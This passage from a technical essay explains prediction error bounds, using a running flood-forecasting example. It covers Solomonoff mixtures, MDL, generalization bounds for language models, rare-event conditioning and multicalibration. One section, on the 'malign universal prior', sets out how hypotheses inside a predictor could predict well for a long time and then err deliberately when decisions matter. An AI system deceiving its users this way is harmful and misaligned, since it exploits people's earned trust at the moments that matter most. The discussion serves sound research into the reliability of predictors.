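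These are limits on an expected number. For a process of only 1,000 bits, Markov's inequality gives at most a 5% chance that 693,000 or more forecasts will be off by at least 0.1. That doesn't rule out errors this large in every daily forecast for a lifetime. The guarantee is much more useful for a program that makes thousands of predictions a second.

Hutter also bounds the number of wrong predictions when P is random. Suppose that someone who knew P would still get 20% of forecasts wrong. Hutter's upper limit on the mixture's error rate is then 51% over 10,000 forecasts, which is too weak to be useful, and 22.4% over a million. A bound of the same form covers decisions whose loss lies between 0 and 1, such as whether to carry an umbrella, provided that the decision does not influence what happens next, as opening a dam would.

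### Predicting with the single best model

The authority's river model is a single trained model, not a mixture. Its nearest equivalent here is the MDL choice, the candidate with the shortest total description of itself and the history so far. In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) proved that its forecasts also converge to the true probabilities if P is on the list. But their bound on the total squared error is proportional to 1/w, whereas the mixture's is proportional to ln(1/w). With a weight of 2^(-1000), the mixture's bound is a few hundred, while the MDL bound has more than 300 digits.

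They give an example in which the difference is real. In river terms, a sluice gate is shut, and 1,000 equally weighted candidates disagree about when it will open. One correctly predicts that it will never open. Each of the others predicts a different opening day, from day 1 to day 999, after which the gate stays open. On day 1, the mixture gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the gate opens that day. The probability it gives to opening on the current day rises as candidates with earlier dates are ruled out, and reaches one half on day 999, but the mixture's total log loss is only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

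One version of MDL finds the best description of the history followed by "open" and the best description of the history followed by "shut", then compares the two. They are equally good each morning, so the forecast is 50% for 999 days and the total loss is 692 nats. Using only the single best candidate can be worse. If the earlier dates have very slightly more prior weight, the best candidate each morning is the one in which the gate opens that day, so the authority would be certain of an opening and wrong 999 days in a row.

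Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain the difference informally. An error by the mixture eliminates half of the candidates by weight, whereas an error by the single best model may eliminate only that model.

A single model can also have infinite log loss. Suppose the two equally weighted candidates are a fair coin and a coin that always lands tails, and the true coin is fair. If the first toss is tails, MDL selects the coin that always lands tails, which gives heads a probability of zero, so the log loss is infinite if the next toss is heads. The mixture's total expected excess log loss is at most ln 2.

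The MDL result is less alarming for independent data. Poland and Hutter give a second example, with a fair coin and candidates with smaller and smaller biases, in which the total squared error is again proportional to 1/w. The error in this example shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a very long time, and they consider this tolerable in practice. They also cite proofs that the error always falls quickly for independent records if the prior meets an extra condition from Barron and Cover that limits the total weight of complicated models. The sluice gate example shows that dependent data require some further assumption. This matters for trained models because Poland and Hutter regard fitting a neural network with a complexity penalty as, roughly, a search for the single best description.

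### When the errors happen

Solomonoff's theorem limits the total of a forecaster's squared errors, however long the sequence, but not when they occur. It would allow a forecaster to be almost exact for a century and then wrong by 0.1 every day for decades. Solomonoff inferred from the theorem that individual errors must shrink faster than 1/n, but Poland and Hutter point out that this does not follow, because squared errors need not decrease steadily.

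For independent records and a simple class of models, the typical error after n records is about 1/√n. Chernov and colleagues note that the universal mixture covers too many processes for any useful bound of this kind at a particular time. They consider a process that produces some number of 0s and then 1s forever. Suppose the change comes after about a million 0s, at a point that takes 20 bits to describe. Nothing in the 0s indicates that the change is coming. Up to a constant factor, the mixture gives the first 1 a probability of at most one in a million, so it loses about 14 nats or more on that forecast.

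This is consistent with Solomonoff's bound because K is the length of a program for the whole process, including the date of the change. If engineers are going to dredge the channel in ten years, K already includes the bits needed to describe the dredging. Solomonoff discusses a similar case, in which someone asks a system many questions about algebra until its errors are small and then switches to linguistics. He says that K suddenly increases, because a program that can answer both kinds of question is longer than one that answers only algebra questions, and the larger K allows for large errors in the new subject. The theorem still holds, but it would not have helped anyone who relied on the errors staying small. He also says that we normally do not know K, so the authority has in effect exchanged one unknown, the entropy, for another.

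Chernov and colleagues tried to bound the errors that remain after a given history. Their first result bounds the future excess loss by (K′ + K″) ln 2, up to a constant, where K′ is the length of the shortest program for P when the program can read the history, and K″ is the number of bits needed to describe the history's length. Their example is a sequence that repeats one random color picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Solomonoff's bound allows about 6.3 million errors, the number of bits in the picture. After the mixture has processed the picture once, the new bound allows only a small constant number.

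This is a large improvement when the past contains nearly all the information about the future. For the sequence of zeros followed by ones, K″ is the 20 bits that describe the length of the run, so the new bound still allows the late error. Chernov and colleagues prove that a term of this size is unavoidable for some histories. The authority also cannot work out K′ without knowing P.

### Computing the mixture

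Averaging 1,000 river models is easy, but no algorithm can compute the universal mixture, which sums over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing anything. A program can approximate the mixture's value from below, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that we never know how close the approximation is. Solomonoff adds that we cannot know whether a given program has the largest weight, so the best we can do is find programs whose total weight is as large as possible in the time available.

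Smaller classes avoid the problem. For finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, Hutter mentions a related method that runs quickly and has links to the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. Averaging all programs up to a certain length and running time also gives a computable mixture, whose total loss exceeds that of any of those programs by at most about that program's length. But there are more than 10^300 programs of 1,000 bits, and the guarantee compares the mixture only with programs that finish within the time limit.

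### Hypotheses that err on purpose

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign", meaning that some of its hypotheses predict well for a long time and then make false predictions at moments that matter. Mark Xu expanded the argument with further examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The universal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a short program could simulate a whole universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that civilizations elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. If they can control the part of their universe that the program reads as its output, they can make it match the data that such a civilization is collecting, say from a camera. The program then gains weight with every correct prediction. When the civilization is about to make an important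 decision, the beings could output a false prediction that benefits them.

The argument also requires such a program to have substantial weight compared with an honest one. An honest program for the camera's data must describe the laws of our universe and also specify which camera, out of everything in the universe, it is predicting. The beings can concentrate on data that somebody will use for important decisions, which might save many of the bits needed to specify the camera. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* describes how they could sample civilizations, find the sequences to which those civilizations apply the universal prior, and favor the sequences where corrupting the output is most valuable.

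Suppose the malign program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one. As long as the two make the same forecasts, the odds stay at 2^100 to 1 in favor of the malign program, however much data arrives. If it then forecasts 90% when the true chance is 50%, each such forecast lowers its log-odds by about 0.51 nats on average. It starts with an advantage of 69 nats, so it could make about 136 of these forecasts before the odds became even. The total loss of about 69 nats is well within the limit of 693 nats for an honest program of 1,000 bits.

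Late errors can occur without intelligent beings, as the run of zeros showed. Christiano's argument adds a reason to expect errors when they do the most harm.

Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discussed whether the error bound answers the argument. One reader cited the bound as a reason to trust a mixture with limits on length and running time. Another replied that malign hypotheses can stay well below the bound because they predict well on average and can choose when to err. The same reader added that they could make false predictions about actions that nobody is likely to take. This second reader seems to be right about what the bound implies. If a false forecast of disaster persuades the authority to keep the dam shut, no observation will contradict the forecast.

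Another reply is to accept the predictions. Cole Wyeth (2025) describes a former view that the universal prior reflects correct reasoning. If it gives a high probability to our being inside a simulation whose makers will interfere, perhaps we should take that possibility seriously too, and its predictions are not an attack. Wyeth has since moved some way toward Christiano's position. The reply depends on the universal prior being the right one. If a mixture's prior gives too much weight to such simulations, no data can correct it until the forecasts differ.

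Some critics doubt that the beings could do what the argument requires. The post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the universal prior is uncomputable. Beings inside a program can only compute what programs can compute, so it is unclear how they could predict what someone using that prior would do. A reply to the post grants that a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor it is meant to influence, but argues that problems commonly have algorithms of very different efficiency. The beings might also be able to influence the predictor by understanding it well enough, without reproducing its calculations. Nobody in these exchanges has measured how much weight such hypotheses would have in the mixture, so it remains a matter of judgment.

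Any predictor people could build would have limits on computing time, and these would exclude most simulations of whole universes. One commenter on Wyeth's post points out that they would usually exclude simulations of our own universe too. The programs left with the most weight might then be efficient learning algorithms with their own priors, and the bound on total error does not show that those priors are harmless.

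Another commenter noted that the mixture learns as soon as the simulators' predictions fail, for example when a predicted reward does not arrive. The reply was that this may be too late if the decision was irreversible. A limit on total error is useful to a forecaster who loses a little with each error, but it offers little protection to an authority that can lose a town because of one bad flood forecast.

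## How tight are these bounds for large neural networks?

Even for the river model, with 100 times as many records as parameters, the Occam bound allows a gap of 24 percentage points. Many neural networks have more parameters than training cases, and at 16 bits per parameter the Occam bound for such a network is vacuous, so researchers have looked for much shorter descriptions of these networks. The best bounds for language models are now well below the loss of a random guess, but they are much looser than a held-out test and apply to altered versions of the models.

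### A brief history: random labels and the first useful bounds

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. One network with 1.6 million parameters correctly labeled every training image and about 86% of new images. When they replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same network again, it still fitted every training label but did no better than guessing on new images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95% of random labels.

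A bound that depends only on the type of network and the number of images must be the same for the true labels and the random ones. The gap with random labels is 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large for the true labels too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if these networks could represent only simple rules, they would have had a high training error on the random labels, and they did not.

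Description length can in principle distinguish the two networks. Nearly every random labeling of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits to describe. A network that reproduces one needs a description at least that long, and at 3.3 bits per image its bound is vacuous, as it should be. If someone could describe the network trained on true labels in 14,000 bits, the formula for models with no training errors would limit its error rate to about 19%. But its parameters take up 26 million bits at 16 bits each, so the difficulty is finding a short description, if one exists.

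In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They used PAC-Bayes and searched for a posterior that made the bound small (Than and Phan, 2025, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*). Like other PAC-Bayes bounds, theirs applies to a network with random noise in its parameters.

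### The dispute over uniform convergence

Most of these bounds, including the Occam bound, rely on uniform convergence, which means they show that training error is close to true error for every model in some set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on growing numbers of handwritten digits and computed two bounds that measure complexity by the size of the weights and how far training moved them. With ten times as many digits, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds rose by a factor of about 4.8. These networks were trained on one image at a time, and the mismatch was less severe with larger batches.

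Nagarajan and Kolter proved with an example that a better measure of complexity would not always help. Each case in the example has a label of +1 or −1, a few numbers that determine the label, and a long list of random noise. A simple model is trained for one step and then gives each case a score, which is positive if the model's answer is right. On a training case, the informative numbers add 4 to the score and the noise adds about 32, because the weights now include a copy of that case's noise. On a new case, the noise is unrelated to the weights and adds almost nothing, so the score is about 4 and the answer is still right. But if the sign of all the noise in the training set is reversed without retraining the model, the scores on that set become about 4 − 32 = −28, and the model gets every case wrong.

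The original and reversed sets are equally probable. A uniform convergence bound must hold for nearly all training sets and for every model that training produces from them, so it must also hold for the original model on the reversed set. That model's true error is almost zero, but its error on the reversed set is 100%, so the bound on the difference must be close to 100%. This is true even if the bound covers only models with tiny true errors. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a network with 100,000 hidden units, and showed that standard PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem.

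The result covers only bounds on the difference between training error and true error in both directions. It does not cover a bound that works only in the direction we care about, although nobody had an easy way to build one. It also does not rule out useful bounds when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights. Altered models can still have good bounds. In the example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a model with few parameters, a small true error and a non-vacuous bound.

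Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that real networks also combine a simple rule with fine detail specific to the training set, and that compressing a network or adding noise removes the detail. This would explain why the successful bounds apply to altered networks, but they did not test the conjecture. Held-out data can be used to bound the original network's error without altering the network.

### Language models: from documents to tokens

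In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They treated each document as one record so that the records were independent. They also kept the description of the trained network short. They generated its starting weights from a random seed and trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed formula expands into changes to the weights, so the description is little more than that list.

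For a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the bound on loss was 12.12 bits per token. This bound is not vacuous, because assigning every token in the vocabulary the same probability gives a loss of 15.62 bits. But compression made the model much worse. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the same network after ordinary training, and it often produced ungrammatical text. For the ordinarily trained network, the bound was 70.76 bits.

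One reason for the extreme compression is that there are far fewer documents than tokens. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used tokens as the data points instead. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. But the difference between a token's actual loss and its expected loss given the earlier text averages zero, whatever that text was. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and Azuma's inequality shows that it rarely gets very large.

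With this change, storing each parameter in fewer bits (quantization) was enough compression for a non-vacuous bound on LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that writes good text. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size takes up 140 billion bits, or only 0.12 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the dataset the paper used.

### Variance, smoothing and a gap of 1.8 nats

Azuma's inequality allows for the largest possible swing in loss on every token, although most swings are much smaller. Let C be the description length in nats divided by the number of tokens, and let Δ be the range of the loss. The bound on the gap is then about Δ√(C/2). *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* replaces it with

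gap ≤ ΔC + Σ√C,

where Σ measures how far the actual losses stray from the losses that the model's own probabilities imply. Anyone with the model and the training text can calculate Σ. For C = 1/9, Δ = 13 nats and Σ = 0.1, the bound falls from 3.1 to 1.5 nats.

The loss needs an upper limit, which comes from smoothing: mixing the model's forecast with one that gives every token the same probability. If the uniform forecast has a 10% share and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every token gets a probability of at least 1 in 500,000, and no loss exceeds 13.1 nats. Mixing raises the average loss by at most 0.11 nats. The paper chooses the share that makes the bound small, and with V tokens in the vocabulary the full result is

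expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

Smoothing adds the √(2C) term to the bound, and the quantization gap is the rise in training loss from storing the parameters in fewer bits.

The paper works through a typical case, a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio for a fixed computing budget according to the Chinchilla law. With 3 bits per parameter, C is about 1/9. The bound then adds about 1.8 nats per token to the training loss: 1.22 from the C ln V term, 0.03 from the variation term, 0.47 from smoothing and 0.10 from quantization. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on the expected loss is about 3.8, well below the 11 nats of a uniform guess.

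A gap of 1.8 nats is still large, because it means the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the correct tokens could be six times lower than in training. If the entropy of the text were 1.6 nats, close to the Chinchilla constant, the excess loss could be as high as 2.2 nats, and the bound from Pinsker's inequality would be vacuous.

The paper tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. It used versions saved at about 20 tokens per parameter and quantized them to 4 bits. The results exclude the 12-billion-parameter model, which did not quantize properly. Among the other models, the larger ones had better bounds, because the training loss, the loss variation and the quantization gap all fell with size. The C ln V and smoothing terms, which make up most of the gap, did not fall, because C is constant when the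 bits per parameter and tokens per parameter are fixed.

A smaller C requires a description whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The paper estimated from training curves that the information in the Pythia models grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. This estimate could not support a guarantee because it did not come with a code that someone could decode.

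### Requential coding

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, constructed such a code. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a trained model, which they call the student. Alice and Bob both start with the same untrained student, the same training procedure and the same random seed. Alice also has a teacher, a model that she trains on real text. They repeat these steps:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. Bob can generate the same series, because he has the same student and the same seed.
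2. Alice compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the candidates. She picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher.
3. She sends Bob the number of that batch.
4. Both of them train their copies of the student on it.

If the student already matches the teacher, Alice can use the first candidate, and its number takes only a few bits. If the teacher gives some batch a probability a million times higher than the student does, Alice may need to look through about a million candidates, and the number takes about 20 bits. The average message length is roughly the KL divergence from the teacher to the student. The remaining overhead is negligible for batches of half a million tokens.

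The description length of the final student is the sum of these divergences over all of training. It does not directly depend on the number of parameters. It also leaves out most of the randomness in the text, because Bob needs only some sample from the teacher, not the particular text Alice trained on.

Nobody sends these messages in practice, because Alice's search time grows exponentially with the divergence, but a bound only requires that the code exists. Qiu and colleagues instead drew the batches directly from the teacher and added up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. Their figure is the expected length of the messages. For one model with 100 million parameters, they estimate that the actual length would very probably be within 1% of that figure.

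At 20 tokens per parameter, the code took close to 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. The resulting bounds were tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit quantization that loses no accuracy, and they tightened further as models grew. For a 247-million-parameter model that predicts text one character at a time, the gap was 0.26 nats per character, or roughly 1 nat per four characters, about the length of a token. If the number of bits per parameter keeps falling as it did in these experiments, the gap will shrink toward zero for very large models, but this is an extrapolation that no theorem implies.

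They also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the description grew with every pass while the number of distinct tokens stayed the same. The bound was best after about one pass and then got worse. A 4-bit description has the same length after ten passes as after one, so a bound based on it could not have captured this effect.

The next table uses their formula, gap = C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C, to show how the gap depends on description length. The table is an illustration, not a result from any of these papers. It assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and Σ = 0.3, which is about what the Pythia results imply for a 7-billion-parameter model. It leaves out any loss from quantization or distillation.

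| Bits per parameter | C ln V | Loss variation | Smoothing | Gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 reduces the gap by about two-thirds. The tenfold cut from 1 bit to 0.1 reduces the gap only fivefold, because the terms in √C now make up most of the gap. A gap of 0.02 nats would require about one bit for every 290 parameters.

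If the training loss is again 2 nats and the entropy is 1.6, then at 1 bit per parameter the excess loss is at most 1.09 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average TV to 0.74. Shorter descriptions can lower this limit, but only to 0.45, its value when there is no gap between training and expected loss.

### What exactly the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to a smoothed version of a quantized or distilled model. With requential coding, it covers only the student. Quantization changes a model less than distillation does, but it can still remove knowledge. Lotfi and colleagues found that as they compressed a model harder, it lost memorized facts sooner than the ability to recognize patterns. At 4 bits per parameter, smoothing gives the uniform forecast a weight of about 12%, so a program that wrote text with the certified model would pick about one token in eight at random.

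The bound applies to the average next-token loss when each context stays exactly as it occurred in the training data and only the next token is drawn again. In the river example, this is the average loss if we went back to each evening in the records and let the next day happen again. The bound does not cover weeks of weather that never occurred in the records.

If every context in a text left only one possible next token, redrawing the tokens would change nothing. A lookup table containing the whole text would then have no loss on either the training tokens or the redrawn ones, but it would be useless on any other text. Real text is less predictable. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to estimate the entropy of the next token in training contexts and found that it was still high after hundreds of tokens, so a table would do badly on many of the redrawn tokens.

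They also estimated the guaranteed quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, and it correlated at 98% with accuracy on other tasks. This is some evidence that performance on old contexts carries over to new ones, but it comes from a few models in one family, and the redrawn tokens came from another model. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* acknowledges that the step from single tokens to whole new sequences is still poorly understood.

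### Unaltered networks and test sets

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of a large network without modifying it, by measuring how often it disagrees with a simpler surrogate model on fresh inputs. For a CIFAR10 classifier with a test error of 5.8%, a bound based on the size of its weights was about 4 × 10²¹ percent. Their method gave bounds of 35% with a compressed surrogate and 28% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate.

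These results relied heavily on held-out data. The compressed surrogate began as a network trained on half of the training images, and describing what it then learned from the rest took only about 30 bytes. The tightest bound, 17%, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the images and tested on the others.

Than and Phan report bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet classifiers. One has 645 million parameters and a test error of 12%, and its bound is 30%. These figures have a serious problem. The formula adds an amount to the training error that depends on the number of images and how they spread over 200 regions, but not on the network. With the simplest choice of regions, this amount is 36.7 percentage points, which is more than the entire 30% bound.

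Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network was wrong on 4.8% of its random training labels, so the formula would put its error on new cases at 41.5% or less. The true figure is 99.9%, because any guess at a random label from 1,000 categories has a 0.1% chance of being right. The theorem is stated for every network that depends on the training data, so this network is a counterexample. The proof probably goes wrong where it treats the network as fixed while the training data vary, which is valid only for test data.

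A test set gives tighter bounds with much less effort. Suppose a laboratory keeps 10,000 documents out of training and mixes a uniform forecast into the model's predictions with 1% weight, which adds at most 0.01 nats to the loss. The loss then has a range of 15.4 nats, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between test loss and expected loss to 0.19 nats per token with 95% probability. With a million documents, the limit is 0.019. These bounds apply to an almost unaltered model and cover new documents from the same source as well as new tokens in old contexts.

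In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) bound a frozen model's loss using the number of internal features that are active on a dataset. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model's loss would give a tighter bound, but say it would not explain why the model generalizes.

At present, bounds from description length are used mainly for that explanation. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with shorter descriptions, even though they have more parameters. If the descriptions had grown faster than the training data, the bounds would have loosened as models grew, and there would be less reason to expect further reductions in training loss to carry over to new text. A test set can measure the gap between training loss and loss on new text only after a model is trained.

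## How much can error grow when the model is conditioned on a rare event?

A held-out test bounds the river model's average error over all days, but the hospital needs to know how likely the water is to reach it if the river floods. The error in that answer is at most the average error divided by the probability of a flood. Without more information, no better bound exists.

### Dividing by the probability of the event

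Let E be an event, such as a flood tomorrow, with true probability p, and let q be the model's probability for it. The probability of any particular outcome in E is the probability of E times the probability of that outcome given E. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the excess loss splits into three parts:

ε = KL(p‖q) + p × ε(E) + (1 − p) × ε(not E).

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The first part is the cost of misjudging how likely E is. ε(E) is the divergence between the true and model distributions given E, and ε(not E) is the divergence given that E does not happen. None of the parts can be negative, so p × ε(E) is at most ε, and

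ε(E) ≤ ε/p.

The total variation distance given E is then at most √(ε/(2p)), by Pinsker's inequality. The chance of a flood on a real river varies from day to day, and the bound applies to the average over flood days rather than to each flood.

The table shows the limits for a model with an ε of 0.001 nats, which is very accurate compared with the earlier examples.

| True probability of the event | Largest excess loss given the event (nats) | Largest TV given the event |
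|---|---|---|
| 1 (no condition) | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.99998 |

Pinsker's inequality is vacuous in the last row, so the figure there comes from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives as TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). That figure is below 1, but so close to 1 that it is almost no use to the authority.

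To guarantee that the probabilities given a flood are within 0.1 on average, the authority would need an ε of at most 0.00002. If the model's log loss can reach 6.9 nats, confirming an ε that small with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 180 billion held-out days, even if the authority knew the entropy.

The first part of the chain rule also limits the error in the model's flood probability. If the true chance of a flood is 0.001 every day and ε is 0.001, the model's probability must lie between about 0.00016 and 0.0031, so it could be about six times too low or three times too high. At either extreme, this error accounts for all of ε, so the model's other predictions would have to be exactly right.

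### A model that reaches the limit

Similarly, the total variation distance given E is at most TV/p. This distance is the sum of P(x)/p − Q(x)/q over the outcomes x in E where the difference is positive. If p ≥ q, replacing q with p can only increase each difference, so the sum is at most 1/p times the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over outcomes where P is larger, which is at most TV. If q > p, swapping the roles of P and Q gives the smaller bound TV/q. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) and *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for the GHZ Game* (2020) both state this bound with an unnecessary extra factor of 2.

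The following model attains both bounds. It gives floods their correct probability of 0.001 and is exactly right about every day without a flood. When the river floods, the water reaches the hospital with a true probability of 0.8, but the model gives 0.1, so a hospital relying on it would badly underestimate the danger. The TV distance is 0.7 given a flood and 0.0007 overall. The excess loss is 1.36 nats given a flood, and ε, the overall excess loss, is 0.00136 nats. Both overall values are exactly 0.001 times the values given a flood.

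The bound on TV is tighter if one divides the excess loss ε by the event's probability p before applying Pinsker's inequality. If ε is 0.001 and p is 0.01, this order gives a bound of 0.22. Applying Pinsker's inequality first gives a bound of 0.022 on the overall TV, and dividing that by p gives 2.2, which is vacuous because TV cannot exceed 1.

*Independent Process Approximations for Random Combinatorial Structures* (2013) replaces complicated random structures with simpler ones and uses a bound of this kind to derive a practical rule. Conditioning on an event is safe if its probability is large relative to the approximation error. If the event is very unlikely, one should change the approximation.

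The same arithmetic applies to error rates. The Occam bound limited a 1,000-bit model with no training errors to an error rate of 0.7% on new days. Suppose the river passes its warning mark on 1% of days. All of the errors could fall on those days, so the model could be wrong on 70% of them. If real floods occur on one day in a thousand, being wrong about every one would add only 0.1% to the error rate, a seventh of what the bound allows.

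The model made no errors on the 100 floods in its training data, but the formula applied to those records alone gives a limit of about 700%, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. If the model borrowed from abroad also made no errors on those records, its error rate on floods would be at most 3%, because nobody chose it for its performance on them.

### Long documents and events that never happen

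For a language model, the relevant ε is often that of a whole document. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) applies the chain rule once for each token to show that the KL divergence between two distributions over documents is the average excess loss per token times the number of tokens. An excess of 0.001 nats per token therefore becomes 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. If we then condition on something true of one document in a hundred, the upper bound on the KL divergence rises to 100 nats. Reducing that bound to 0.1 nats would require an excess of a millionth of a nat per token. The Chinchilla estimate for a model with 70 billion parameters was 0.25 nats per token.

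A prompt is also an event. At an entropy of 1.6 nats per token, a typical 100-token prompt has a probability of about 10^(-69), so dividing the error bound by this probability gives no useful guarantee for that prompt. Low loss does guarantee low error on average over prompts from the same source as the training text, but that guarantee is of little use for an unusual prompt.

When p is zero, the middle term of the chain rule disappears, whatever the model predicts given the event. If P never opens the dam and the model gives an opening a probability q, the cost is −ln(1 − q), and it is the same whether the model expects the town to stay dry or to drown. No value of ε, not even zero, constrains the answer. (An opening that the authority decides on is also a query from a different distribution, which raises further problems.)

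### Bounding the worst ratio instead of the average

For rare events, a limit on the largest ratio between true and model probabilities would be much more useful than a limit on the average log ratio. If the model's probability for each outcome were within a factor of 2 of the truth, its probability for any event, however rare, would also be within a factor of 2, because an event's probability is the sum of its outcomes' probabilities. Every conditional probability would then be within a factor of 4.

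In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use a one-sided version of this idea to limit copying. They train two models on separate halves of the data, so a copyrighted work that occurs only once is missing from one half. For each possible output, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and rescale so that the total is 1. If the TV between the two models is 0.5, the combined model gives any event at most twice the probability that each model gives it. It therefore copies a work at most twice as often as the model that never saw it.

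A version of the bound also holds for KL divergence if the log ratio stays near its average except with some small probability δ, but this version adds δ to the bound. If δ is 0.001, the added term is as large as the probability of a flood.

Vyas and colleagues can bound the largest ratio because both of their distributions are models, whose probabilities a program can compute. The authority cannot bound it for the river, because its records provide no evidence about the ratio for an outcome that has never occurred.

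### Checking a list of events

The authority can do better by deciding in advance which events matter and testing the model on each. With 100 held-out flood records, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the measured and true error rates on floods to 0.12. For a list of 1,000 events with at least 100 held-out records each, the union bound raises this limit to 0.22 for all of them at once, and for a million events it is 0.29.

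So the amount of data needed depends much more on how rare the events are than on the length of the list. Collecting 100 records of an event takes about 10,000 days if its probability is 0.01 and about 100,000 days if it is 0.001. The authority has only about 100 floods, and if it holds them all out, the model has to learn about floods from days without any.

A failed test only shows where the model is wrong. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that also corrects the model. A river forecaster is calibrated if the river rises on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. This requirement is weak, because forecasting the long-run average every day meets it. Similarly, a lender could assign everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan and be calibrated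 for the community as a whole, while treating its creditworthy members unfairly. Multicalibration requires the forecasts to be calibrated, within some tolerance α, inside every group in a chosen family of groups, which may overlap.

The algorithm finds a group and a forecast level where forecasts and outcomes disagree, shifts those forecasts, and repeats. Suppose that 1% of all days have melting snow and a forecast of 20%, and the river rises on half of them. Raising those forecasts to 50% lowers the mean squared error by 0.01 × 0.3², or 0.0009. The mean squared error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1,111 corrections of this size. Because the corrections lower the error, multicalibration also sacrifices little accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can have a mean squared error within 6α of the best in any chosen set of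 predictors.

The required number of records is proportional to ln N/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), where N is the number of groups, α is the tolerance, and γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. This number doubles if the number of groups is squared, grows about 32-fold if the smallest group becomes ten times rarer, and grows about 45-fold if the tolerance is halved. One reason so many records are needed is that each correction depends on the results of earlier corrections made with the same records, as when someone revises a model after every test.

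*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how the minimum number of records grows as the allowed error shrinks, for a somewhat different measure that multiplies the error in each group by the group's share of cases. Apart from logarithmic factors, halving the error takes eight times as many records, compared with four for ordinary calibration. This holds even in very simple cases, where the true probability rises in steps with a single input. A small fixed list of groups takes fewer records. Five yes-or-no properties, for example, divide the days into at most 32 cells, and the authority can forecast the average outcome in each cell. But because the measure is weighted, bounding the error within a group again means dividing by the group's share p. An error of 0.001 in this measure still allows an error of 0.1 in a group with 1% of the cases, and any error at all in a group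 with 0.1%.

The groups must also be identifiable when the forecast is made. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%, and it does rain that often in each. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's. But nobody could have picked out the sunny days beforehand, so no forecaster could have treated them differently. For the hospital, this means the authority should make "the river floods" an input and train the model to predict what the water then reaches.

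### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses tests to define how good a model must be for nobody to be able to refute it with data. A test receives a case and an outcome, which is either real or drawn at random using the model's probability. The model is outcome indistinguishable for a family of tests if each test accepts real and simulated outcomes equally often, within a tolerance t.

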